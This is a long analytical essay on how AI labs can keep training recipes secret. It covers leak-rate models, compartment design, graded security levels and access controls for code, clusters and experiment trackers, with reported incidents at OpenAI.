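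Other parts are useful mainly together, but a skilled thief may be able to work out what is missing. If any four parts were enough to reconstruct the fifth, the chance of losing the whole recipe would be about 4.4 percent, more than ten times the original figure.

### Grimes's model of secret-keeping

Historical cases offer one way to estimate p. David Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used them to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, which would require a very large number of people to stay silent. He took three secrets that came out through people inside the institutions concerned:

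- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program lasted six years, with at most 30,000 people involved.
- In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes counted 6,700 people and 25 years.
- The FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence involved about 500 people and lasted six years after the bureau learned of the problem.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of leaking by the time it came out, and calculated the yearly leak rate per person that this implied. The rate was about four in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest rate, up to about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 percent chance of a leak. At the highest rate, up to about 42 people could.

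All three of Grimes's rates are lower than the 0.1 percent in the illustration. At these rates, a secret that 1,000 people know has a 61 to 99 percent chance of surviving two years, compared with 14 percent at 0.1 percent. Amodei's view that a 1,000-person company where everyone knows everything is guaranteed to have a leaker implies a much higher rate than Grimes's. Even a 95 percent chance of a leak within a year would require p to be about 0.3 percent, 12 times Grimes's highest estimate.

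Grimes's formula differs slightly from the simple one because he calculated the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, then treated it as the average number of leaks per year. The two formulas nearly agree when that chance is small, but Grimes's average cannot exceed one leak a year however many people know the secret. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking per year, his formula gives the secret a 28 percent chance of surviving two years, while the simple formula gives 14 percent.

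Within three days of publication, a reader found a more serious error. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that for groups whose size changes, Grimes had applied the leak rate at the end of a period to the whole period. In one of his examples, the chance that a secret had come out rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Grimes (2016) replaced the equations in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size still stand.

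The correction matters for AI labs because their projects grow. If 10 people know a technique in its first year and 200 in its second, the total is 210 person-years, which gives an 81 percent chance that the technique stays secret at p = 0.1 percent. Counting 200 people in both years would give 67 percent.

The corrected formula reappears in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which still treats leaks as independent events.

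### Criticism of the historical evidence

The corrected equations still rely on Grimes's data, which cover only secrets that had come out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging all toupees by the ones people notice, which are the bad ones. If better-kept secrets exist, his estimates of p may be too high.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen gives the fullest criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objects that Grimes counted the staff of whole institutions, most of whom could not have known the secret. In the PRISM case, for example, Grimes counted the agency's entire workforce of 30,000 people. Grimes had acknowledged this and chosen large numbers to be generous to the conspirators.

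Overcounting the people who knew a secret makes p too low, so this error works against the bias from studying only exposed secrets. The error could be very large. If only 120 people had known about PRISM, Grimes's method would give a yearly rate of about 0.1 percent, the same as in the illustration. His data therefore do not show whether 0.1 percent is too high or too low for an AI lab.

Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee secret lasted 40 years, not 25, because the study was unethical from its start in 1932. He concludes that several thousand people can keep a secret for decades. This is a fair objection to Grimes's claim that secrets with 1,000 or more holders quickly become untenable, but it does not refute his formula, which at his lowest leak rate gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years.

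Hagen, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, notes that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing, but found out about it while working at or for the institution. This is a good reason for a lab to count everyone who can open a file, not only the people who wrote it.

Hagen's remaining major objection is that a leak often fails to expose a secret. Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, described the NSA's access to phone company data in 2006, and two NSA employees also came forward. Little changed until Edward Snowden, a contractor, produced documents in 2013. A government can deny an accusation and wait for the public to lose interest. An AI lab cannot count on that, because a competitor that hears of a new training method can test it on a small model to see whether it works.

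Grimes's whistleblowers wanted to stop something they thought was wrong, but few people would feel a moral duty to reveal a better optimizer. A lab employee is more likely to sell a recipe, reveal it through carelessness, or take it to a new job. Grimes also measured how long the public took to find out, but a stolen recipe may never become public.

### Whether large groups can keep secrets

People who have done classified work are often more optimistic about keeping secrets than Grimes. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, the liaison between the US military and the CIA in the early 1960s. Prouty described how officials compartmentalized plans so that no single leak would reveal too much, and suggested that some of the people involved were professional secret-keepers. Hagen thinks it is a mistake to judge such people by how talkative politicians behave.

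A software developer who spent about six years on an isolated military network similarly argues that AI lab employees could learn to keep secrets. By the developer's account, colleagues on that network did so because they understood why secrecy mattered. The developer claims only that this works well enough for governments to rely on it.

Aschenbrenner reports that several people at quantitative trading firms told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms have kept that advantage. AI labs resemble them in having small, valuable secrets and highly paid staff. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because trading firms whose methods leaked may have gone out of business and so be missing from it.

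Organizations that took secrecy very seriously have still lost secrets, which is the first reason to doubt that labs can keep a training recipe secret. When Amodei discussed leaks on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Patel recalled that spies had copied the design of the implosion bomb. Aschenbrenner himself notes that hackers stole 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. Governments lose secrets even though they can threaten leakers with prison and require intensive vetting, which labs cannot do.

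Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists, who were most worried about what intelligence agencies call human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion, planting job candidates and drawing information out of people in conversation. The specialists also thought that even an amateur attacker could feasibly exploit former employees. These are expert judgments rather than counts of real incidents, but they are consistent with how often people in the industry change employers.

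Much of the disagreement is about how long a secret must last to count as kept. An intelligence agency may need to protect an agent's name for decades, whereas an AI lab may need to protect a training trick only until it releases its next model. At the leak rate in the illustration, fifty people would have a 95 percent chance of keeping such a secret for a year, and a 78 percent chance even if the true rate were five times as high.

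The general idea behind a technique is harder to protect than the details. According to Windows Central, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said that just learning someone else has done something makes it far easier to do. A competitor can learn that much from a product announcement. Labs may do better to let the general idea spread within the company and let only a few people see the settings and failed experiments that would save a competitor the most work.

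## Drawing the boundaries between compartments

Splitting a recipe among several groups protects it only if few people belong to more than one group. A lab determines this overlap when it designs its compartments. It has to rank its insights, set the boundaries between compartments, put someone in charge of each compartment, list who has access, decide what information may be shared outside it, and update the access list as people change teams.

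Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) has rules for nearly all of this. Conjecture, a small AI safety startup, wanted to keep its staff from spreading discoveries that would speed up AI development in general. Some of its rules would not work at a company with thousands of employees, but such a company would face the same decisions.

### Ranking the insights

A lab's ranking of its insights should start from the harm that disclosing them would do. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for formal labels, such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", with criteria that reflect both competitive damage and security risk. An insight's label guides which compartment it goes into, who approves access and what extra protection it gets. They leave each company to rank its own insights.

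Suppose a lab has found an optimizer that halves the cost of training. It works in almost any model and leaves no sign in the product, so it deserves the highest label. The lab also has a method for running models faster on its own custom chips. A competitor with different hardware could do little with this method, so a lower label is enough, even if both save the lab the same amount of money. The idea behind an unreleased product may need the highest label until launch and none afterwards, because users will then see it.

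The number of insights that deserve a compartment is debatable. *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies have little "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less computing power and worse data. If that is right, a lab could manage with a few compartments. But similar performance is weak evidence that the closed labs' techniques are worth little, because a technique that halves the cost of a training run is very valuable to its owner even if a competitor reaches the same performance by spending more.

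Conjecture made secrecy the default for any new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and the company's secrecy coordinator had to justify a refusal. The rule is sensible for a company that does such work only occasionally, because nobody can take back a secret once it is out. At a frontier lab, almost every project is meant to advance capabilities, so the same rule would give nearly every project the top label, and the lab could no longer use the labels to tell more sensitive projects from less sensitive ones.

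### Where one compartment ends

A boundary hinders any work that has to cross it, so a lab should draw it where little work needs to cross. Access logs can help by showing how many people on one side of a proposed line used material from the other side in the past few months.

Conjecture found whole repositories easier to separate than individual files, and whole projects easier than single issues within them. Ideas were the hardest to keep track of, so the company tried to attach each one to a repository or project that already had a boundary.

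Many labs already have separate teams for data, pretraining and post-training, and compartments can follow these stages. A leak from one team then exposes only part of the training recipe. But these boundaries interrupt any work that adapts one stage to another, such as choosing data to suit a training method, and they would have divided K2-Horizon's overlapping data teams. General techniques, such as optimizers, are also hard to assign to one compartment because they may be useful at several stages.

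Dividing a single stage among several teams can help against sabotage as well as theft. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which Chinese operatives steal the credentials of several pretraining engineers and learn what the lab's data filters miss. They then plant poisoned code in public repositories, and the lab trains its next model on it. If different teams ran different parts of the filter, the operatives would have to compromise more teams.

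OpenAI's tents follow projects instead. Membership is easy to define, and OpenAI can remove a tent once the product is released. But building a model takes techniques from every stage of development, so one member of a project may be able to leak the complete recipe. Project boundaries mainly hinder the reuse of work between projects. OpenAI could hardly have reused work from GPT-4.5 in GPT-4o if neither team had been able to see the other's methods. Two closed projects may also spend months solving the same problem separately.

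On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei described Anthropic's compartments as each containing a single compute multiplier. A boundary this narrow works well for a technique that engineers can use without understanding it, such as an optimizer that a training program calls by name. But it makes debugging harder, because an engineer whose run fails may not be able to tell whether the hidden technique caused the failure.

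A boundary between research and production keeps experiments away from the people who run finished systems. Many experiments never reach a product, so a small group can keep their results to itself, including the failures. The boundary also disrupts handovers, because engineers need to understand a technique to make it fast, and researchers may need production records to find out why a released model behaves badly. Many more people need to know about a technique once it goes into production, so the boundary protects techniques still in research better than those already in use.

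The last option is to separate general techniques from those specific to a dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software. OpenAI divided computing jobs in a similar way during the Astra lockdown, and doing so interrupted training itself.

A permanent compartment for dangerous capabilities would disrupt the work of people who test models for those capabilities and of researchers whose general improvements turn out to have dangerous uses. A lab may not know whether a technique belongs in the compartment until it has trained a model with that technique. The compartment would also leave out most compute multipliers.

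Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest drawing boundaries according to who needs access and whether an insight exists as code, documents or memory. They suggest tighter limits for techniques that work in many models or will stay valuable for a long time. They don't recommend one scheme for every lab. A lab can combine several kinds of boundary, but the number of compartments rises quickly. For example, dividing each of three projects into four training stages creates 12 compartments.

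### Owners and authorization lists

Every compartment needs an owner, a named person who decides who gets access and what information can be shared outside it. The project leader is the obvious choice, because judging whether someone needs a particular detail takes technical knowledge. But a leader with a deadline is tempted to admit anyone who might help, and loses nothing by refusing an outsider whose work matters to another team.

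Conjecture limited its project leaders' discretion over who joined. Any member of a secret project could propose a newcomer, first to the leader and then to all the current members, who could object. The coordinator settled objections and could veto someone everyone else had accepted. This is practical for a project of ten people, but consulting 300 members about each newcomer would take too long. A larger lab could let the owner decide and have a second person check the decisions.

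The authorization list records those decisions. At ISL3 it matches each named person to the access they may have, and every addition, removal and temporary exception needs documented approval. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want a written description of each compartment that states its purpose, the types of insight it may hold, and the repositories and systems that belong to it. Without this description, an employee who creates a new file can't tell whether it belongs in the compartment. Including a reason and an expiry date beside each name on the authorization list would make later reviews much quicker.

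Conjecture listed everyone who knew each secret, including people outside the company. Such a list would be useful to a spy, so Conjecture stored each one where only the project's members could open it.

### What may cross, and what happens when people move

Conjecture treated everything related to a secret project as secret unless the project's members had agreed in writing to release specific information to a wider group, a practice it called whitelisting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe another method, in which a member of the compartment answers an outsider's question with a summary that leaves out the technique.

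Whitelisting suits facts that many people need, such as how much memory a new model will require, while a summary suits a question that comes up once. Somebody who needs a new summary every week should probably be inside the compartment. Even if each summary is harmless by itself, a person who asks enough questions about the same recipe could work out much of it, so the owner should consider each new request together with the earlier ones.

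Outsiders can ask for information only if they know whom to ask. Conjecture let employees say that they were working on a secret project but nothing more, and ideally nobody without a need to know would learn how many such projects existed. Part of the coordinator's job was therefore to know what every project was about.

Authorization lists go out of date when people change teams. At ISL3, a lab regularly checks them against the access that its computer systems and doors allow. Conjecture planned to review its lists every quarter and to put people who had left a project on a separate list, because they still knew the secret.

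The list of former members matters because someone who transfers can know about both compartments, even if the lab removes their old access the same day. If a recipe has five parts and an engineer moves to a new part every year, the engineer will have worked on all five after four moves. The early knowledge may be obsolete by then, and labs can make that more likely by slowing transfers between the most sensitive compartments. An owner who sees only current members would underestimate how many people know the whole recipe.

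Secrets should also leave their compartments once they stop being valuable. Conjecture made this difficult by requiring every member and the coordinator to agree before a secret could go to a wider group. Publishing it also required the agreement of a strong majority of trusted outsiders. One cautious member could therefore keep an obsolete technique secret indefinitely. A lab could instead give each compartment an end date, based on how long the insight is likely to stay valuable, and require the owner to justify an extension.

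### How the requirements tighten

RAND's first security level includes no compartments, and the second has only informal ones. Managers and team leaders share sensitive research only with people who need it, and anyone who wants wider access has to explain why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention authorization lists in their overview of the second level, but their detailed requirements introduce the lists at the third, ISL3. Starting the lists at the second level takes little effort and gives a lab most of the information it will need for ISL3.

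At ISL3 the lab documents its compartments and gives each a codename. Members receive training and sign a nondisclosure agreement specific to the compartment. Software enforces the authorization list, so when the owner removes a name, that person loses access to every connected system. The lab also records what passes between compartments and looks for unusual patterns, such as someone repeatedly copying material from several compartments into one place.

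When software enforces the boundaries, an intruder who takes control of the system that checks identities may be able to enter every compartment. At ISL4, the lab therefore gives each compartment its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own system for managing them, so that a thief with one compartment's keys cannot read another's files. The lab also removes as many shared databases and services as it can, requires two people to open the most sensitive insights, and has independent assessors try to get around each boundary.

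An employee who belongs to two compartments can combine what they know from each, even if the compartments use separate keys. ISL5 therefore limits staff in the most sensitive compartments to one compartment or a closely related set. Moving to another is rare and requires a formal review and, where appropriate, a cooling-off period. The compartments occupy separate, physically hardened facilities and use different suppliers, and nobody works from home on the insights they protect.

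Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed secure rooms for outside auditors of AI models. In such facilities, they write, people usually hand in their phones, guards are armed, and staff regularly inspect the soundproofed room for hidden devices. They left open whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 percent or by a factor of ten. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that this kind of security would severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the single-compartment rule particularly hard for AI labs because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

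### Dr. Chen's request

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one request through all five levels. Dr. Chen, the fictional researcher who received an entire training recipe in a chat channel, needs to know only how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. She works on the Data Curation team, and the recipe belongs to the Training Process team. From ISL3 up, her team's compartment is called SUMMIT and the Training Process team's is called ALPINE.

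| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | Who approves it | What an attacker with her account gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | The full recipe, which she reads in the other team's repository | Nobody, because any employee may open it | The recipe and the company's other insights |
| ISL2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data | The Training Process team leader, after a request through her manager | Her own team's material and anything others have shared with her, including the summary |
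| ISL3 | A summary that an ALPINE researcher has checked for techniques and settings | The owner of ALPINE | SUMMIT material and the summary; requests to other compartments may trigger an alert |
| ISL4 | The same kind of summary, with a hidden marker that identifies her copy | Two authorized members of ALPINE | SUMMIT material and the summary, but no key to ALPINE's files |
| ISL5 | The same kind of summary, on a storage device that two people hand over | Two ALPINE researchers prepare it and a security officer reviews it | SUMMIT material and the summary, but only from inside SUMMIT's isolated network |

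Most of the improvement in the last column comes at ISL2, where the lab only limits who can open a repository and asks a team leader to write a summary. With those two measures, an attacker using Dr. Chen's account no longer gets the recipe. What Dr. Chen receives hardly changes after ISL2.

The higher levels protect against failures that her account alone doesn't reveal. At ISL2, the team leader might send the whole document in a hurry, and nobody else would notice. At ISL3, the owner has to authorize the transfer, and the monitoring system flags it because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. At ISL4, an attacker who controls all of SUMMIT's servers still can't decrypt ALPINE's files. At ISL5, ALPINE and SUMMIT have no network connection between them.

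Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that such an attacker would learn nothing about ALPINE. This is slightly too strong, because SUMMIT's servers also hold the summary. A competitor could learn something useful if the summary included the fact that the recipe works much better with a high proportion of computer code. All four levels with compartments therefore depend on the judgment of whoever writes the summary.

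The case is also easy because Dr. Chen knows exactly what to ask and a short answer is enough. A researcher trying to find out why a training run failed might need to look through the settings without knowing which one matters. A summary would not help much, so the owner would have to either admit the researcher or leave the problem to ALPINE's own staff.

At ISL5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may see its origin and destination but not its technical content.

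### Compartments that are too broad or too narrow

A compartment that includes nearly everyone protects very little, and even a short access list can gradually grow that long. All-or-nothing access, which SiliconANGLE reported in OpenAI's early tents, encourages this growth because an engineer who needs one result has to see the whole project or do without it. Managers who want the work done will usually grant access, so the tent fills with people who need only a small part of the information in it.

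An owner can detect that a compartment is too broad by comparing the authorization list with the access logs. If 400 people are on the list and only 60 have opened anything in the past three months, the owner should ask whether the other 340 need access. If all 400 use the compartment but each uses only a small part, the lab should divide it.

Vague membership causes a similar problem. Conjecture had a middle category, "private", for information it shared with loosely defined groups. The company considered this a necessary evil because it could not formally track every exchange of ideas, but it told staff to use the category sparingly.

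Compartments can also be so narrow that ordinary work constantly crosses their boundaries. Suppose 200 researchers each need one transfer a week, and each transfer takes 15 minutes from each of two approvers. The approvals would take 100 hours a week, not counting the time spent writing summaries. Busy approvers would soon stop reading the requests carefully, and some researchers would go back to pasting recipes into chat channels.

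More compartments also make monitoring harder. Five compartments have 20 possible routes from one to another, while 30 have 870. A system that raises an alert the first time anything uses a route could produce hundreds of harmless alerts, and a real theft would be easy to miss among them.

When a boundary is too narrow, owners often grant temporary exceptions. If nobody ends the exceptions, the people who hold them become members in practice, without the scrutiny members receive. An owner who keeps granting the same exception should whitelist the information or propose merging the two compartments. Merging lets a single leak expose more, but makes the remaining boundaries easier to enforce.

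### People who belong to every compartment

Some employees tend to have access to every compartment: executives who choose between projects, senior researchers who combine techniques into one model, and administrators who run the computers. Even a few dozen such people can undo most of the benefit of dividing a recipe among compartments.

Conjecture deliberately gave one coordinator access to everything. This was the chief executive, with other senior staff next in line for the role. The company wanted someone who could answer questions about secrecy, and it thought whoever set its strategy should know everything it was working on. A larger lab may also need such a person, but it should count how many other people have the same access without anyone having decided to give it to them.

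Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't ban staff from belonging to several top compartments until ISL5, but they expect that by ISL4 no single insider can obtain a complete set of insights. A lab aiming for ISL4 has to reduce the access of its senior and technical staff well before it builds separate facilities.

Executives are probably the easiest group to remove from a technical compartment. An executive deciding whether to fund a training run needs to know that a technique cuts the cost by 30 percent and how reliable that estimate is, but rarely needs the equation. The lab can give executives results by default and let them request technical details in particular cases.

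Administrators are harder to exclude because they maintain the systems that hold the secrets. If each compartment controls its own encryption keys, an administrator can move and back up files without being able to read them. Similarly, the clerks who relay Dr. Chen's request at ISL5 handle the transfer without seeing its technical content. Repairs may still require giving an administrator more access, but the lab can limit that access to one task and a short period.

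The senior researchers who assemble the final recipe are the hardest to compartmentalize because their job is to combine techniques. Under one ISL3 measure, software combines the sensitive components only when a job runs, then removes the assembled version or restricts access to it. Each team can supply its part without seeing the others, and the senior researchers have less need to hold every part. Someone still has to investigate when the parts work badly together, so a lab will probably keep a group with full knowledge. It should choose that group deliberately and keep it as small as the work allows.

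AI assistants that can search all of a company's code need the same scrutiny. An assistant should be able to read only what the person using it may read. That is not enough if the assistant was trained on documents from several compartments, because its weights may then contain the secrets. At ISL2 and above, a lab has to review the risk before it trains any model on material that contains the lab's insights.

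## Controlling access to code, data pipelines and experiment logs

An authorization list protects a compartment only if the company's computers enforce it. If Dr. Chen is not on ALPINE's list but can open its code repository, she is a member in practice. Enforcement is harder at an AI lab than at most companies because ordinary research copies parts of a training recipe into many systems, each with its own permissions.

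### Why training systems resist compartments

A training run leaves parts of the model's recipe in at least five places. To start one, a researcher takes code from a shared library, writes a configuration file and submits a job to a cluster, a large group of connected computers. The job reads training data from a common file system and regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. An experiment tracker records the settings and results, and a dashboard shows the job's name and owner to everyone waiting for the same machines.

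Labs share a cluster across teams because chips are too expensive to leave idle, and because dividing it equally among five compartments would limit every job to a fifth of the chips. A shared code library lets one engineer fix an error for everyone, and a shared file system saves teams from maintaining several copies of the same data.

Experiment logs are especially awkward to restrict because the settings they record are both sensitive and useful. K2-Horizon's developers halved their planned batch size after comparing settings and results from small runs. If the settings had been hidden, they would have known that one run performed better than another but not why.

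### OpenAI's monorepo

A monorepo is a single repository that holds most of a company's code. An engineer who improves a shared library can update every program that uses it in one change. But GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its code, grants read access only to whole repositories. As Plumb (2026) explains in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, a company can require a folder's owners to approve changes to it, but cannot hide the folder from someone who can read the rest of the repository.

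Reuters described the consequences at OpenAI in a November 2026 story that AsiaOne republished. Its five main sources said staff had raised security concerns with senior executives and the board even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some employees concluded that management was more interested in keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than in security. They thought the controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

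The monorepo was one of their main examples, because anyone who could open it could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The dense, complicated code may once have deterred a thief, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, so people who lost access to the code could still have read explanations of it there.

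Three people said that researchers' changes to the internal tools OpenAI uses to test its models did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes the same Reuters story. OpenAI said that it now reviews them periodically.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories, and that the monorepo did not contain all of its code, its model weights or other critical details of its models.

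An incident in July 2026 supports part of the employees' account. In *Hacking OpenAI*, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini (2026) of the security company Hacktron AI describe taking over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to the company's GitHub account, and the researchers used Codex to propose a harmless change to the monorepo. They reported the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them.

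Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Plumb reports that they stopped before reading any source code. A Wall Street Journal story, which 张 summarizes in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, reports that they read some files and stopped when they realized the contents might be sensitive. OpenAI said it had found only "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes. None of these accounts suggests that they took a training recipe, but a hostile intruder would have had no reason to stop.

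The Journal's unnamed sources also said the monorepo held algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but no weights. This is hard to fully reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the repository lacks critical details of its models. OpenAI may keep its most valuable techniques elsewhere and leave many lesser ones in the monorepo. Whether that is adequate depends on how OpenAI ranks its insights, since even a technique that cuts the cost of every training run by 5 percent would be worth stealing.

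The report that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026 comes from one person, and the company's own description differs slightly. OpenAI announced on November 2 that it planned another "security sprint", a period of concentrated work on its defenses. It said that 25 percent of its *product* engineers had taken part in the previous one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Product engineers usually build what customers use, while production engineers keep systems running, so the two figures may describe different groups. Taking part in a sprint also sounds more temporary than reassignment. Both versions imply a large effort, but finding and fixing weaknesses does not necessarily include dividing the monorepo.

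### Moving secrets into separate repositories

Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for Pennsylvania whom Plumb interviewed, thinks code with different security boundaries may not belong in the same monorepo. A lab can put an optimizer in its own repository, let only people in the optimizer's compartment read the source, and give everyone else a packaged version that their programs can call.

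When a lab moves sensitive code, such as an optimizer, out of its shared repository, it can easily overlook the old copy. The repository keeps earlier versions of its files, so anyone with access can still recover the deleted code from the history. To remove it fully, the lab has to rewrite the history, which disrupts everyone's work, and find the copies on employees' laptops. Starting a sensitive project in a separate repository is much easier than moving it there after two years.

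Code that uses a separate repository also reveals some of what the repository contains. Every program that calls the optimizer contains its name and the settings it accepts. A configuration file might include a switch called "separate update for each attention head", which reveals the idea behind DeepSeek's refinement of Muon even if the switch is off. Neutral names help but make the code harder to understand. Packaging is weak protection in Python, the language of most machine-learning research, because a Python package often includes readable source code. To hide the source code, the lab would have to compile the sensitive part or run it on a server that users cannot inspect.

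### Roles, attributes and temporary access

Once the code is in separate repositories, the lab needs rules for who can open them. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as "pretraining engineer", and assigns people to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this method at ISL2. The method is simple, but broad roles give people access they don't need, and narrow roles can become numerous. A lab with 12 compartments that wants separate roles for reading, editing and administering each one needs 36 roles.

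Attribute-based access control, which they add at ISL3, compares facts about the person, the file and the circumstances each time someone asks to open something. A rule for all 12 compartments might be:

```
ALLOW reading IF
    the file's compartment is on the person's list
    AND the person's security training is up to date
    AND the company manages the device
    AND the device is in an approved location
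```

An ALPINE researcher at an office computer would satisfy all four conditions. The same researcher on a personal laptop would fail the third, and Dr. Chen, who belongs to SUMMIT, would fail the first on any device.

The rule can fail when its data is wrong or missing, such as when a manager forgets to report a transfer or someone saves an ALPINE file without a compartment label. The system should refuse access to unlabeled files in sensitive areas, though this will sometimes lock people out of harmless ones. The rule also doesn't control what an authorized person does after opening a file.

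Some people need powerful access only occasionally. An administrator account that can always open every compartment is exposed for all 168 hours of the week. If the administrator needs that access for four hours a week, granting it only for those hours cuts the exposure by about 98 percent. At ISL3, the administrator has to give a reason, such as a repair request, and the system later removes the access and records how the administrator used it. Administrators do routine work on an ordinary account.

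Temporary access works better against a stolen account than against a dishonest administrator, who could copy a training recipe in minutes during a genuine repair. An intruder might also use the stolen account to request more access, so a second person should check that the repair is real before approving the request. If a large training run fails at night, however, that person will be tempted to approve any request without checking it.

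Two years before the Reuters story, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a system of this kind called AccessManager, an internal service that sent each access request to designated approvers. More than one person had to approve access to storage containing model weights, and permissions for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the service to steer employees away from overly broad roles. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested roles that would grant access to it, and humans checked the result.

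The 2024 description also covers the research clusters. OpenAI used role-based rules for computing jobs and blocked any network connection it had not explicitly allowed. The company had therefore confirmed a deny-by-default policy for its research environment a year before the Financial Times reported one. It allowed exceptions, with other safeguards in place, because research needs change quickly.

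OpenAI listed algorithmic secrets among the things this infrastructure had to protect, but it called unreleased weights "paramount" and described the strictest approvals for them. It said several people had to approve any code added to the version that ran its infrastructure, but it did not describe any limit on which employees could read research code. This fits the employees' later account, since a company can guard its weights closely while leaving much of its code open to its engineers.

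The description is now old. In 2024, OpenAI built its research infrastructure on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but its more recent job advertisement, *Principal Software Engineer Infrastructure Security*, describes infrastructure spread across several clouds. Using several clouds requires keeping more permission systems consistent with each other, and OpenAI may have changed or replaced AccessManager since 2024.

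### Clusters and shared storage

Access rules for individual people can fail once a job starts, because the job usually runs under a service account, an identity that belongs to software. Suppose every job on a cluster uses the same service account, which can read all the training data. Dr. Chen cannot open ALPINE's folder herself, but she can submit a short program that copies its contents into her own folder. The file system allows the copy because it checks the service account's permissions instead of hers.

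To prevent this, a lab can give each project its own storage and service account. It can have the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, reject anyone not on the project's list. Each project also needs its own credentials (the passwords and digital keys its programs use). If an engineer accidentally leaves one of these keys in a shared script, whoever finds it can open only that project.

Files still need protection after a job has read them. At ISL3, each file carries a label with its compartment and handling rules, and the operating system can use the label to stop someone from copying the file to an unapproved folder or cloud account. But if a researcher retypes three settings into a new document, that document has no label. A job may also leave data on a machine that another team uses next, so the lab has to clear the machine between jobs.

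Even with separate storage, employees can infer a surprising amount from the information that they need in order to share a cluster.

| What colleagues can still see | What they might work out |
|---|---|
| A job's name | The technique, if the name describes it |
| Number of chips and running time | The size of the project: 10,000 chips for 60 days is 14.4 million chip-hours |
| Names and sizes of data folders | The sources of the training data and roughly how much of each the lab uses |
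| The size of a checkpoint | The optimizer: AdamW stores two extra numbers per weight, while Muon stores one for most weights |
| An error message in a shared channel | The names of hidden functions and the order in which the program calls them |

Many people at a lab have the expertise to infer the optimizer from a checkpoint's file sizes. For a model with 100 billion weights, at four bytes per number, the extra numbers AdamW stores take up 800 gigabytes, and Muon's take up a little over 400. Someone who knows the model's size could tell the two apart from a list of file sizes, without opening any files. The list could show that the lab had stopped using AdamW, the standard optimizer, though it would not reveal a new optimizer's equation.

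A lab can hide much of this by giving jobs neutral names and limiting what other teams see to the times when machines will be free. The operations staff who investigate failures still need to see which job is running on which machines. Putting the most sensitive project on a separate cluster would hide more, but would make it harder to lend its idle chips to other teams. A separate cluster is probably justified for a few projects at most.

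### Experiment trackers

An experiment tracker needs tighter restrictions than the cluster because it puts settings, code versions and results on one page. To restrict access, administrators usually divide the tracker into projects, each with its own list of members. If the projects match the compartments, a data researcher can't browse optimizer experiments, including the failed ones.

The lab then has to decide what other teams may see. Members of the compartment could have access to the full record, while outsiders see only the final score and the cost of the run. Outsiders could then decide whether to adopt a technique, but not investigate why it failed.

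A training chart can reveal more than a lab intends. Suppose a lab keeps its batch size secret but shares a chart showing that the model had processed 34 billion tokens after 1,000 training steps. Dividing the tokens by the steps gives a batch size of 34 million tokens, the same as K2-Horizon's. The shape of the curve may also show when the lab changed the learning rate or the data mix. A chart for outsiders should therefore leave out the step count or show only the end of the run.

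Shared dashboards can undo the restrictions. Suppose an executive asks for one page comparing every team's best runs, and an engineer builds it with an account that can read every project. Anyone who can open the page can see results from all the compartments, and if each result links to its run, a careless setting may expose the run's configuration too. It is safer for each compartment to send approved numbers to the dashboard than for the dashboard to pull data from every project.

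Personal access keys are another weak point. Researchers use them to let their programs write to the experiment tracker, and a key often gives access to every project its owner belongs to. Someone who works in three compartments and pastes their key into a shared notebook exposes all three. A key that can only add results to one project still lets a program log its results, but exposes far less if it leaks.

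### Combining sensitive parts only when a job runs

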